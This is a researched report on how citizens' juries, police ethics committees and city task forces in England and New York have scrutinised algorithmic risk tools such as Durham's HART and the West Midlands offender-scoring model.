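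The tool was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions about a suspect, such as how long ago their last offence was, and the answers lead to one of the three groups. Each tree's questions are based on a different random sample of past cases, so the trees often place the same suspect in different groups. The tool's forecast is the group that most of the trees give.

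HART's trees were trained on about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, using 34 variables, most of them about past offending. The others included gender, postcode and the number of intelligence reports the police held on the person. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, put the number of decision points at more than 4.2 million. Durham could have published them all, but readers would have needed a huge amount of time to understand them. By comparison, anyone with a calculator can check a score from OxRec, the Dutch probation tool.

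Builders of a random forest can also make some errors count for more than others. Durham's police force itself decided that the worst mistake was to forecast low risk for someone who then committed a serious offence, and it accepted more false alarms to avoid this. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, call this a value judgement embedded in the model.

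Urwin, Durham's head of criminal justice, tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 and put the rate of the worst mistake at 2 per cent. Overall, its forecasts were right 62.8 per cent of the time, but it had forecast high risk in only 52.7 per cent of the cases where a serious offence followed.

### The RSA jury

The RSA's jury met on 12 and 13 May, 2 June and 13 October 2018. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* gives the jury's question as "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" Automated decision systems include any computer system that makes or informs a decision, such as HART.

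A recruitment company found 29 jurors from across England and Wales, and between 25 and 29 took part throughout. It aimed for equal numbers of men and women, with at least a fifth of the jurors from ethnic minorities and at least a fifth with a disability. It also balanced people who felt positive, neutral and negative about AI. Each juror could earn £355, and the RSA covered travel and accommodation.

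In a YouGov survey of 2,074 adults for the RSA that April, only 9 per cent knew that the criminal justice system used automated decision systems. After respondents were told about this use, 60 per cent opposed it.

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, paid for the jury. The RSA says on its question-and-answer page that it kept editorial control and treated DeepMind's comments like anyone else's. It chose the 24 witnesses with support from an advisory group that it had also selected. The words "if any" in the jury's question allowed jurors to reject automated decisions altogether, but asking people about conditions tends to lead them to propose some, as these jurors did.

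The question also limited discussion of job losses. Jurors kept raising the fear that machines would take people's jobs, and facilitators brought them back to the topic by reminding them of the question, which hung on the wall at every session. The jurors still included protection against unemployment in their final list.

### What the jurors asked about HART

Two witnesses presented HART: Urwin, who oversaw its use in Durham, and Marion Oswald, a University of Winchester academic who had helped write a checklist for police forces considering such tools. They had written a paper about HART together, so Oswald was not entirely independent of the people she was reviewing. The RSA mentions no witness on HART who opposed it or who had received one of its forecasts.

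Oswald asked the jurors to consider whether a suspect's gender was relevant to the decision, and how suspects could challenge a forecast if they could not understand it. She also pointed out that the forecast places a person in a statistical group and does not necessarily reveal anything about that individual's future.

The jurors worried most about postcodes, which they thought might bias the results. The developers had also recognised this danger. If the police use the forecasts to concentrate on high-risk postcodes, they will arrest more people there. Those arrests then enter the data for the next version of the model, which rates the same postcodes as even riskier. Fair Trials reports that Durham had also bought postcode profiles from the data company Experian, with names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". The RSA's account of the session does not mention these profiles.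 Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* notes that the force was removing some of the postcode information, but the RSA does not credit the jury with this.

Some jurors were sceptical of the accuracy rate, which they heard was 62 per cent. They debated what rate would be acceptable but did not settle on one. One juror asked whether a desk sergeant who did the same checks would reach the same decision as the machine. Durham was already testing this by having officers record their own forecasts. In early results, officers and HART agreed only 55.5 per cent of the time, partly because officers avoided both extremes and forecast moderate risk for 61.4 per cent of suspects. Finding out whether officers or HART were right more often would take two more years.

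Jurors also wanted to know whether a custody sergeant could overrule HART. Witnesses repeatedly assured them that the tool only supported the officer's decision. This assurance also helped ease the worry that a suspect cannot reason with a computer.

The jurors wanted suspects to receive an explanation that described Checkpoint and its entry rules, listed the data HART used, and gave the main reasons for the person's risk group. Many objected to a counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Suspects can do little or nothing about their criminal record or postcode, so the information would not help them. For serious cases, jurors wanted a person to deliver the decision face to face.

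Opinions on HART remained mixed, but the jurors were slightly more open to it than to police facial recognition. The RSA suggests that this may be because HART seemed to prevent crime rather than punish it. That description fits a moderate-risk forecast well, but a high-risk forecast made someone ineligible for the alternative to prosecution.

The jury's conditions applied to automated decision systems in general. Those most relevant to HART were:

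- The data behind the system should be free of bias and include enough people from minority groups.
- The organisation should collect no more data than the system needs.
- The system should only predict, and a trained professional should decide.
- Independent outsiders should audit the system, and audits should be regular.
- The organisation should tell people when it uses such a system.
- People should have a legal right to an explanation and an appeal.
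- Safeguards should be stronger where a wrong decision could do more harm.

It is hard to say whether HART met these conditions, because the jury set no minimum accuracy and a model that learns from arrests cannot easily be free of bias if policing is uneven. The demand for a legal right to an explanation also went beyond the data protection rules described to the jurors, which required an explanation only when a computer made the decision entirely by itself. HART fell outside that requirement because it advised an officer, and this human involvement had reassured the jurors.

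### The workshops on policing

The RSA thought a citizens' jury was a poor way to hear from minorities because their particular experiences are "likely to be drowned out" in a group that mirrors the population. It therefore held two workshops for young people from ethnic minorities, mainly men, because police technology was more likely to affect them. Over 20 people took part. The first workshop was at Goldsmiths, University of London, in November 2018, and the second was at Hackney Community College in February 2019. Adam Elliott-Cooper, who had worked with community groups that monitor police misconduct, helped to design the sessions.

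The workshops dealt with facial recognition and stop and search, the police power to search people in the street. They provide no direct evidence about HART, but one participant made a point that the jury's discussion of accuracy had lacked, that it is "easy to say 70 percent if you're never at risk" of a search. The participants had mostly bad experiences of the police and felt that officers stereotyped them. Several thought the police should not use facial recognition unless it was perfect.

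Others doubted that even perfect accuracy would help, because a biased police force could still use the system in a biased way. "It matters who is on the database to begin with," one said. A couple of participants thought instead that an accurate system might be fairer than current practice, because it would screen everyone and not only people like them.

The jurors had also called the police institutionally racist when they discussed facial recognition, so the two groups held similar views. The jury held its last session in October, before either workshop, so the jurors had no chance to discuss the workshops' findings, though these could still influence the RSA's report.

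### The Coventry and Manchester juries

In April 2018 the British government asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions. Both took part in a session on explanations held by the RSA's jury. The ICO and a patient safety research centre hosted by the University of Manchester then commissioned two more juries.

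The juries had to decide whether AI systems should explain their decisions even when this makes them less accurate. Each had 18 members and met for five days, in Coventry from 18 February 2019 and in Manchester a week later. Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a British social enterprise, ran them with the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the method in the 1970s.

On the first two days, the jurors heard neutral talks on AI and the law and then one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations. ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) describes four cases that they considered on the next two days:

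- a hospital diagnosing strokes
- the health service matching donated kidneys to patients
- a company shortlisting job applicants
- a police force choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution

In each case the organisation could choose between three imaginary systems. System A was an expert system, which follows explicit rules, so anyone can trace its reasoning from start to finish. It was right 75 per cent of the time. System B, a random forest like HART, was right 85 per cent of the time, about as often as a human expert. It could show which variables mattered but not how. System C used deep learning, a method based on large networks of simple calculations. It was right 95 per cent of the time and gave no explanation.

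For each case, the jurors listed advantages and disadvantages in small groups. They then voted anonymously and could give up to three reasons. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, published the combined votes of the 36 jurors:

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
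| A | 75% | Full | 0 | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
| B | 85% | Partial | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| C | 95% | None | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |

In 1,000 decisions, System A, which gave a full explanation, would make 250 mistakes, and System C, the most accurate, would make 50. In the criminal justice case, 15 of the 36 jurors thought a full explanation was worth the 200 extra mistakes. The other 21 gave up a full explanation to get better accuracy. No system won a majority, and 28 jurors rejected System C.

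The two juries voted similarly in every case except recruitment, where Manchester's votes split evenly among the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose System B.

### Why the jurors chose differently

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives, acting quickly and avoiding waste. A more accurate match would mean fewer rejected kidneys and fewer patients returning to the waiting list. Many felt an explanation would add little, because patients could not change the facts behind the decision. One wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Jurors also noted that doctors do not usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke.

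The jurors saw more uses for an explanation in the criminal justice case. It could show offenders what to work on during rehabilitation, start a conversation between the offender and the police, make the process clearer to victims, and help to reveal bias. HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from one of the research groups involved, reports that jurors wanted an explanation to prove that the criminal justice system was not biased.

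Some jurors doubted the accuracy figure. One wrote that accuracy mattered less "because the data [are] so subjective anyway", and another did not believe AI could judge something as abstract as the potential to reoffend. These jurors were not really trading accuracy for an explanation, because they did not accept that the more accurate system would make better decisions.

Jurors who chose System C reasoned that a wrong forecast could damage a person's future or put the public at risk. One juror also expected the system to remove the personal bias of individual officers. The jurors debated this case more passionately than the others.

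On the last day, no juror thought organisations should explain AI decisions in every context. Most cared less about an explanation where a human would not normally give one, and only one juror wanted AI to meet a higher standard than people in such cases. From this, van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set different rules for different fields instead of creating a right to an explanation in all circumstances.

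The RSA's jurors had also accepted AI more readily in medicine than in policing. The RSA attributed this largely to trust in the health service and distrust of the police. In the 2019 votes, jurors wrote more about the purpose of an explanation and the quality of the data. Both accounts could be right, since people who distrust an institution have more reason to ask it for explanations.

### How much the votes can show

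The organisers recruited mainly through a job website, which supplied 32 of the 36 jurors. They offered £500 for five weekdays, plus £25 for expenses, and 451 people applied. They chose jurors to match census figures for age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and the RSA's survey on attitudes to automation. This was a quota sample of people who had answered an advertisement, although the Jefferson Center lists it as "random selection".

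The jurors matched the population reasonably well. A third had a degree, compared with 27 per cent of the population, and a quarter were not white, compared with 15 per cent. Job-seekers may care more than most people about why an employer rejected them, so the method of finding jurors could have affected the votes on recruitment. It seems less likely to explain why System C received 33 votes in kidney matching and only 8 in criminal justice, since the same people voted on both.

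The accuracy levels are a bigger problem. The organisers chose 75, 85 and 95 per cent to give jurors a clear and consistent choice, without claiming that real systems perform this well. HART's accuracy was 62.8 per cent, below the lowest of these. The figures are not strictly comparable, because HART assigned people to one of three groups, but jurors who knew its accuracy might have been less willing to give up explanations. A single percentage also doesn't show how many of the errors would be dangerous and how many merely cautious, which Durham had considered most important.

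The trade-off between accuracy and explanation was an assumption. The ICO acknowledged that some experts consider it artificial, but kept it because a forced choice would show how much jurors valued explanations. At discussions with industry that March, some participants said that organisations blamed technical limits when their real concern was cost. Van der Veer and colleagues also accept that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. If that is true of predicting reoffending, System C would be no more accurate than System A. The votes are therefore better evidence of what jurors value than of which system a police force should buy.

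The choice of witnesses may have widened the gap between medicine and criminal justice. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke survivors, while in the other two they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff and criminal justice experts. Someone whom the police had refused a place in rehabilitation might have made the jurors more insistent on reasons, or might have told them that a correct forecast mattered more. Both juries heard the same witnesses, so the similarity of their votes does not show whether the choice of witnesses affected the result.

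### What the juries influenced

The results of the 2019 juries went to the ICO and the Turing Institute, and jurors met policymakers at a workshop that May. Industry participants who saw the results generally thought what the jurors wanted was modest and achievable.

Under the final guidance, organisations should be transparent and accountable, consider the context and reflect on how their systems affect people. The advice on context matches the juries' clearest finding, although the industry participants had also stressed context. The juries helped shape advice for organisations nationwide, but they had no say over whether any particular police force should use a risk tool.

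The RSA's jury had even less means of influencing a decision, because it addressed its answer to governments, businesses and civil society in general, and no authority had promised to act on it. The RSA brought the jurors together with people from such organisations in October 2018 and published its report a year later. In it, the RSA warned other organisers that a public exercise can damage trust if nobody acts on the results.

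Durham police continued using HART after the jury. The force stopped in September 2020, according to Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, but Fair Trials gives the end date as 2021, and Kent and colleagues follow it. Durham said that continually refining and updating the model and meeting the ethical and legal requirements took too many resources. The RSA's jurors had asked for this kind of continuing scrutiny. Durham did not credit them with its decision, but its explanation suggests that their conditions would have taken a lot of resources to meet.

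By then the force had compared HART's forecasts with those of its officers for people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART forecast the right group 53.8 per cent of the time and officers 52.2 per cent. HART's low-risk forecasts were right 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for officers.

The officers' result is a better standard for judging HART than a coin flip, and HART barely beat it. Fair Trials likened HART's overall result to flipping a coin, but the comparison is unfair because HART had three groups, so a random choice would have been right only a third of the time.

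Fair Trials also found, through a freedom of information request, that HART had assessed about 12,200 people, many of them more than once. The tool forecast moderate risk 12,262 times, low risk 7,111 times and high risk 3,292 times. Durham police did not release figures on how many of these people joined Checkpoint and how many it prosecuted, so nobody outside the force can tell how much the forecasts affected those outcomes.

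Fair Trials considers such predictions incompatible with the presumption of innocence, since HART scored people who were only under suspicion. Kent and colleagues disagree, arguing that the police have to assess risk anyway and that an imperfect tool is often better than none. They cite a review of 31 studies in which tools were generally more accurate than unaided judgement. Their paper grew out of a working group of academics and police stakeholders. They leave it to a tool's developers, the police leaders who adopt it and the committees that oversee them to decide which errors are acceptable.

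## Advisory panels that review police algorithms in England

Members of a standing advisory panel can examine the same tool several times while the police are still building it, whereas the RSA's jurors disbanded after four days of meetings. West Midlands Police, whose area includes Birmingham, has had a panel for its data projects since 2019. Officials appoint the members, many of whom are academics.

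### The West Midlands committee

In 2018 West Midlands Police set up a Data Analytics Lab, where data scientists build predictive models and other tools. A year later the force and its Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees it, created an ethics committee to review the lab's projects. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* as the first specialist committee of its kind in British policing.

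The members include academics in law, computer science, ethics and philosophy, some lay people, and representatives of the force, the commissioner and other police bodies. The commissioner's office appointed Marion Oswald as chair, and she still held the post in 2024. She had earlier spoken about HART to the RSA's jurors. Interviews for a new member with expertise in data analytics took place in July 2020, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *01072020 EC Minutes and Advice* (2020).

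The committee meets in private every three months. The lab sends briefing papers in advance, and a police officer explains how the force would use the tool. In 2019 the committee also asked for each proposal to come with a data protection impact assessment, which describes a project's risks to privacy. Its terms of reference contain ten principles for judging proposals. For example, a use of data must be necessary and proportionate, it must not discriminate, and someone must have considered the public's views.

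After the discussion, the committee gives one of six kinds of advice:

- approve the project
- approve it with minor amendments
- approve it with major amendments
- reject it
- provide more information, because the committee cannot yet advise
- continue or change a policy that already relies on the lab's work

The chief constable, who runs the force, makes the operational decisions and can reject the committee's advice. The committee has no budget or powers of its own, and the commissioner's staff provide its secretariat.

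Most of the papers and minutes are on the commissioner's website, apart from sensitive material. Few police forces offer outsiders such a record. In December 2025, West Midlands Police responded to a freedom of information request about its AI projects by referring the requester to the minutes and saying it was using four machine learning models.

### Scoring known offenders

Offender managers are police staff who supervise past offenders and try to steer them away from crime. They already gave people risk scores, and in April 2019 the lab proposed a model to do this more rigorously. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee 03042019 Minutes* (2019) describe its two parts. One measured the harm of a person's offences using the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which relies on sentencing guidelines. The other predicted which known offenders were likely to move on to more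 serious crimes. The lab chose the model after testing several, and said a high score would lead to help, such as job training or drug treatment, not punishment.

Members supported the aim but had many questions. They asked how the model differed from HART, and were told that HART informed custody decisions while this tool would direct support. They were more worried about the data. Intelligence reports could implicate people who merely knew an offender, and stop-and-search records, especially of searches that found nothing, could bring police bias into the scores. The lab had removed ethnicity from the model, but members asked which remaining variables might act as a proxy for it. They also asked who would see the scores and whether officers would have to use them.

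The lab had supplied its legal opinion only on the day of the meeting, and the papers contained no privacy assessment. The committee voted unanimously to ask for more information. It wanted new legal advice, a justification for every variable, and a plan for seeking the views of a representative part of the community.

The lab returned in July with Chief Inspector Jane Bailey, who led offender management, to explain how the tool would work in practice. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *20190724 EC Minutes* (2019), the force was managing about 6,000 offenders, but the model's data produced about 48,000. Managing all of them would have raised the average caseload of the force's 314 offender managers from about 19 people to 153. Bailey believed that many of the 48,000 would need no management. She wanted a written protocol on how staff should combine the scores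 with their own judgement.

Members asked for evidence that offender managers were currently missing very high-risk people, because without it the model's purpose was unclear. They suggested an eventual randomised trial and said they were pleased that the model left out people who had only ever been suspects or victims. The lab planned to rebuild the model and to examine the effect of excluding searches that found nothing. The committee again unanimously asked for more information.

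By November 2022 the lab had tested the tool with offender managers and had evaluations from inside and outside the force. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023) record that the outside evaluators reported that people were missing, that there were classification errors and that there was too little training. Both evaluations also listed the lack of data on suspects as a problem.

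The lab now proposed to add people whom the police suspected of an offence but could not charge for lack of evidence. The score would not distinguish between suspects with and without a history of offending. Offender managers thought the change would help them act earlier. One member said it could be justified if the people identified received education or other support instead of simply being arrested. Another objected that the proposal fundamentally changed the nature of "offender" management.

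The committee said it was "uneasy" and asked the lab for a clear definition of a suspect. It also praised the lab for accepting an independent evaluation and its findings on training and the risks of prediction.

The lab had responded to many of the committee's requests, but it was also proposing to remove a limit that members had welcomed three years earlier. Even the earlier version had covered people who had been charged but not convicted, so it never separated offenders from suspects as clearly as the committee's advice implied. When Oswald and colleagues examined the tool for their 2024 study, it was still a test version. The committee's caution may have delayed it, but so may the practical faults the evaluators found.

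Timing also limited what members could do. At the same 2022 meeting, the police presented a cost-benefit analysis of a drug rehabilitation programme. The committee called the analysis "fundamentally unsound" because it had no control group. The work was already complete, so members could only advise on future studies.

### The abandoned serious-violence model

The committee also reviewed projects from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a policing programme funded by the Home Office, the British interior ministry. NDAS worked on a model to predict serious violence and abandoned it in 2020. The superintendent for NDAS attended the committee's meeting that July, so members could question him about the programme. The committee had no power to stop the model, and his attendance does not show that its advice led NDAS to abandon it.

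The committee's role in another project on violence is clearer. In July 2019 the lab presented an analysis of why people under 25 commit serious violence. When a member said it looked like a predictive model, the lab's chief data scientist replied that it could be used as one, but that its purpose was to find general patterns and inform policy. Members asked why the lab needed personal data for the analysis. They also noted that it lacked information on childhood trauma and school exclusion, which other agencies held, and advised that it would not be worth pursuing without some data from those agencies. They unanimously asked for more information.

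The committee approved none of the five proposals outright at that meeting. It sent three back for more information and allowed two to proceed with major amendments. It was therefore willing to withhold approval, although a request for more information is easier for a force to accept than a rejection.

### A study led by the committee's chair

Oswald and colleagues spent six months studying the committee's influence. They read its minutes and papers, looked at some of the lab's tools, and interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six people from the lab and the police, and ten community representatives. The last group worked with people affected by issues such as racism, disability, mental illness and youth justice.

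The study concluded that a committee with diverse independent voices can make police AI more valid and responsible. Northumbria University's press release on the study, *Police use of AI more responsible with an independent data ethics advisory*, reports that the committee's advice led to changes in tools. One officer said of attending a meeting, "I actually had my eyes opened". The university also reports that the committee's work did not impede operational policing.

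Oswald and her co-author Claire Paterson-Young had a stake in these findings. Oswald chaired the committee while leading the study, and Paterson-Young had been a member since the first meeting. The commissioner's office also helped to recruit interviewees. The team tried to limit conflicts of interest by ensuring that researchers did not contact people they already knew, but the study was still not an outside evaluation.

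The study's conditions for success point to weaknesses in the arrangement. Oswald and colleagues say such a committee will succeed only if it includes "genuine representation from the community" that the police serve. It also needs a clear function, visible support from the chief constable and the commissioner, and time for members to understand the technical and legal issues. The ten community representatives could give the researchers their views in interviews, but this gave them no say over the lab's proposals.

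On independence, the study describes the committee as effectively part of the commissioner's own system of oversight. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024) records that the commissioner's chief executive took over as the office's senior representative on the committee in June 2024. Including a senior official may help the committee's advice reach decision-makers, but it also places the organisation that appoints the chair among the members.

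### The Cambridgeshire panel

For several years, the West Midlands committee was praised more than it was copied. A House of Lords committee named the area as an example of best practice, but the West Midlands members heard that the Home Office was unenthusiastic about a paper proposing a national model (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Data Ethics Committee minutes and advice 08.02.23*, 2023). Guidance has since moved closer to the committee's approach. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises in *Governance* that even lower-risk uses of AI should receive ethical scrutiny from a forum separate from the project's managers.

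In August 2026 Darryl Preston, the Cambridgeshire Police and Crime Commissioner, invited applications for the county's first AI ethics panel. He sought professionals with expertise in areas such as data science, law, information security, safeguarding, policing and "community and public interest perspectives". He therefore treated knowledge of the public as one more kind of professional expertise.

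On 9 November the Cambridgeshire Police and Crime Commissioner announced that a panel of "expert volunteers" had met for the first time. The panel advises on the ethical use of AI within Cambridgeshire Constabulary. It can make recommendations but cannot block a tool. The commissioner's office records its feedback and monitors any resulting actions. Preston left the terms of reference in draft so that members could help write them.

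The panel in nearby Bedfordshire can also only advise, but it has a different mix of members. The Bedfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Terms of reference AI advisory panel* provides for community members as well as independent experts, under an independent chair whom the commissioner appoints. Police representatives and the commissioner's staff attend without a vote.

### Why departments avoid asking the public

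Police panels scrutinise such tools locally, whereas officials in central government often avoid involving outsiders. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in how organisations use data, explores why in *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), published on 2 December.

Its researcher, Judith Townend, interviewed eight civil servants and public participation specialists about decisions in justice and education. Townend used a version of story completion, in which people first respond to an imaginary situation. This lets them describe how a department might behave without immediately having to criticise their own.

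Most of the eight interviewees described a culture of risk aversion. They thought colleagues feared what would happen if they opened their work to the public and the media. Money and time were also obstacles, and interviewees saw how much of each senior leaders allocated as a sign of how much those leaders valued public engagement. The interviewees believed the government's push for AI could make public engagement more acceptable if departments designed the exercises well.

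Eight interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. All the interviewees had taken part in government participation projects, so the study contains their impressions of reluctant colleagues, not the colleagues' own reasons. An official who avoided consultation might have mentioned a legal deadline or a belief that the public had little to add. The study is more useful as a list of obstacles to investigate, and Connected by Data itself recommends a fuller survey and independent evaluations of existing work.

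The West Midlands committee meets in private and publishes its minutes later, so officials have time to correct a weak proposal before anyone outside sees it. Public hearings like those in Pennsylvania don't give officials that chance. If fear of exposure is a common obstacle, this privacy may explain part of the appeal of expert panels.

### Whether an appointed panel can stand in for the public

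Supporters of panels can cite the offender model. Four of the committee members at the November 2022 meeting had also attended the first one in April 2019, so they could recognise that the lab's proposal to add suspects would undo an earlier assurance. A citizens' jury would have disbanded long before that proposal, and a new jury would have needed to learn the history from witnesses, perhaps including the lab itself.

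Members' expertise also matters. They asked for tests on new data, spotted a missing control group and questioned proxies for ethnicity. Lay people can learn to ask such questions, as the RSA's jurors did about postcodes, but they depend more on the witnesses the organisers choose. A representative of the National Police Chiefs' Council told a forum in September 2023 that members of ordinary police ethics committees lacked the technical expertise to advise on new technology and complex datasets, according to the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office.

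The case against relying on a panel is strongest where a proposal depends on values. A statistician can estimate how many more people a model would cover if it included suspects, but a professor of law or computer science has no special authority to decide for everyone else whether the police should score people they cannot charge. That decision involves the presumption of innocence and how much risk a community will accept. An appointed panel may also share the assumptions of the officials who chose it. People who have been searched repeatedly, or who have lost a relative to violence, might weigh the same facts differently.

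At their first meeting, the West Midlands members asked the force to consult the community separately, but added that public opinion should not by itself determine whether the model was ethical. This approach allows the panel to check the evidence over several years and a mini-public or a group of affected people to consider what the police should be allowed to predict. Affected people can also form a lasting body, as with Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients.

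Reserving seats for community members is cheaper, but two or three people among a dozen professionals would face technical papers and established habits of discussion, and they would have no more power than the experts. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition from the civil liberties group Liberty, calls for binding rules on data, mandatory independent testing and a regulator able to enforce them. These demands address a weakness that better representation would not fix, which is that a force can refuse good advice from any panel.

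The West Midlands body is now called the Ethics Panel. The Police and Crime Commissioner says in its annual report that the commissioner and chief constable always give the panel's advice "due consideration" before making their own decisions. The panel's continuation also depends on them. The commissioner's role will probably pass to the regional mayor in May 2028, who would then choose whether to keep the panel and whom to appoint.

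## Task forces and community meetings in New York City and Pittsburgh

Members of the West Midlands panel could question the people who had built each tool. New York City appointed a task force in 2018 to advise on its algorithms, but some members spent much of the next year asking which algorithms the city used. The University of Pittsburgh convened a similar body in 2020. Its meetings covered specific systems, including a score that Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used since 2016 to screen child welfare reports.

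### How New York's bill lost its list

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on the algorithms that agencies use to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. The bill would have required agencies to publish the source code and let the public test the systems. Vacca had been unable to answer constituents' questions about decisions made with such systems, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), the AI Now Institute's "shadow report" on the task force.

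Most speakers at a crowded hearing that October supported the bill. City officials doubted it was feasible and feared it would weaken computer security and help people game the systems. A later draft dropped the source code requirement and called for a task force and a public list of systems and their purposes. The final version kept only the task force. The council passed it 47 to 0, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

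The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reprinted the law in its report. An automated decision system, under the law, is any computerised algorithm that an agency uses to make or help make decisions. The task force had 18 months to recommend:

- criteria for choosing which systems need oversight
- a way for people to get an explanation of a decision that affects them
- a test for whether a system disproportionately affects people by race, age, disability or other protected traits
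- a procedure for helping people whom such a system harms
- a way to publish enough information for the public to judge how each system works
- whether the city could feasibly archive its systems and their data

New York City did not have to follow any of the task force's recommendations. Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the members in May 2018. The final report lists 17 members and three co-chairs, all unpaid. The co-chairs were city officials, and the police, schools, transport, social services and child welfare agencies also had seats. The outside members were mostly academics and civil rights advocates. One of them, Khalil Cumberbatch, had spent five months in immigration detention before the state's governor pardoned him. The law required members from charities that represent people affected by the algorithms, but reserved no seats for affected people themselves.

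### The dispute over examples

The task force began by trying to agree on what counted as an automated decision system. The law's definition was so broad that it arguably covered a spreadsheet that sums a column of figures. Outside members kept asking to see what the agencies were using. At a council hearing on 4 April 2019, one of the chairs, Jeff Thamkittikasem, revealed that the city did not plan to give a list of these systems to the public or even to the task force. The chairs also admitted that members had not yet reviewed any city system.

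Two outside members testified at the same hearing (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). Richardson records testimony from the outside members' side that the task force could not do what the law required without this information, and that the council should help it get access.

Some members thought the definition made it too hard to say which tools belonged on a list. They also worried about privacy, security and vendors' trade secrets. These were real difficulties, but other people named systems anyway. The city's comptroller, its chief financial officer, had already written to the task force about eight types of system in use. A week after the hearing, AI Now published a chart of known examples compiled from press reports and public documents. PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) mentions risk assessments at the child welfare agency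 and a system for classifying people in the city's jails. A partial list would have given the task force something to work on while it argued about the definition.

The task force eventually agreed on a procedure for legal review and examined four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. Its report names the departments but not the systems.

### The public forums of 2019

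The first public forum took place at New York Law School on the evening of 30 April 2019. Invited experts spoke for the first two hours, and only task force members could question them. The last hour was for public comment, but nobody had signed up, so advocates used the time to question the task force. They asked whether its report would include any real examples from the city, and outside members said they were still in dispute over access. The chairs ended the session 30 minutes early without giving a reason.

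Twelve members of the public spoke at the second forum a month later. The chairs had just published a checklist for deciding whether a tool was an automated decision system, and task force members disagreed about it in front of the audience. Two tenants from Atlantic Plaza Towers described their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance to their building. They could discuss a particular system in detail, but the task force's remit covered only city agencies, not private landlords. A co-chair and another member later met the tenants' association.

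The city's report lists six more community sessions across the five boroughs. Richardson says the task force's website never gave details of the summer meetings. One, at a Queens library, was advertised only there and on a council member's Twitter account, and few people came.

People can ask for explanations, appeals and tests for bias without knowing which systems a city has, and the task force collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members. The forums also made the dispute over access public. But without that knowledge, nobody could object to a particular outcome variable or cut point, as witnesses did in Pennsylvania, where the sentencing commission had to publish each draft of its tool before the hearings. The task force found that conversations with residents worked best when they dealt with policy areas people felt close to, and that the communities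 it most wanted to reach often had more pressing concerns. A meeting about a score that leads to a visit from an investigator might have seemed more urgent to them than one about automated decision systems in general.

### The report and the shadow report

The city released the task force's report on 19 November 2019. The report mainly recommended creating a central office to write guidelines for agencies, decide which kinds of tool needed most attention and answer questions from the public. Agencies would publish information about their highest-priority tools where the law allowed. They would also consult affected communities when developing or buying a tool, unless this was "contrary to the need for the efficient operation of government".

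Members had not agreed on a new definition or on whether the central office should have enforcement powers. According to the report, they sometimes reached consensus by making a recommendation more general. One submission in the comments collected by the AI Now Institute (2019) had asked for concrete recommendations on matters where the city could act at once. It cited Idaho's law on pretrial risk assessments, which forbids vendors to claim trade secrecy.

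De Blasio responded the same day with an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order to Establish Algorithms Management and Policy* (2019), from the New York City Office of the Mayor, describes the officer as a central resource who would develop guidelines for agencies. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project warned in *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) that the officer had no budget yet and no guarantee of a full list of systems, and that the post might "merely placate public concern". One member publicly criticised the outcome, and MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* describes the city's defence.

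The shadow report, published on 4 December, recommends a public archive of systems, including those an agency considers exempt, and a procedure for challenging exemptions. Agencies would consult affected people several times during development, starting before the design was fixed. If a tool disproportionately harmed a protected group, the agency would have to stop using it or, if stopping would do more harm, redesign it with people from that group.

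Richardson's account is partisan. The advocates whose work it praises helped write it, and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, sat on the task force and endorsed the shadow report. But the city's report confirms its central point, that members disagreed over whether they needed to see examples and eventually saw four. The two accounts differ more about the public meetings, which the city considered an important first effort.

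### What New York requires now

A week after the task force reported, Peter Koo, a former chair of the council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make agencies report their systems every year. The city now publishes such reports under Local Law 35. For 2025, the police department reported three algorithmic tools, the fire department and the Department of Social Services five each, the public schools seven and the mayor's office twelve, according to the City of New York's *LL35* (2026). The Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice reported none. These counts still depend on what each agency considers an algorithmic tool, but the dispute over definitions no longer prevents the city from publishing them.

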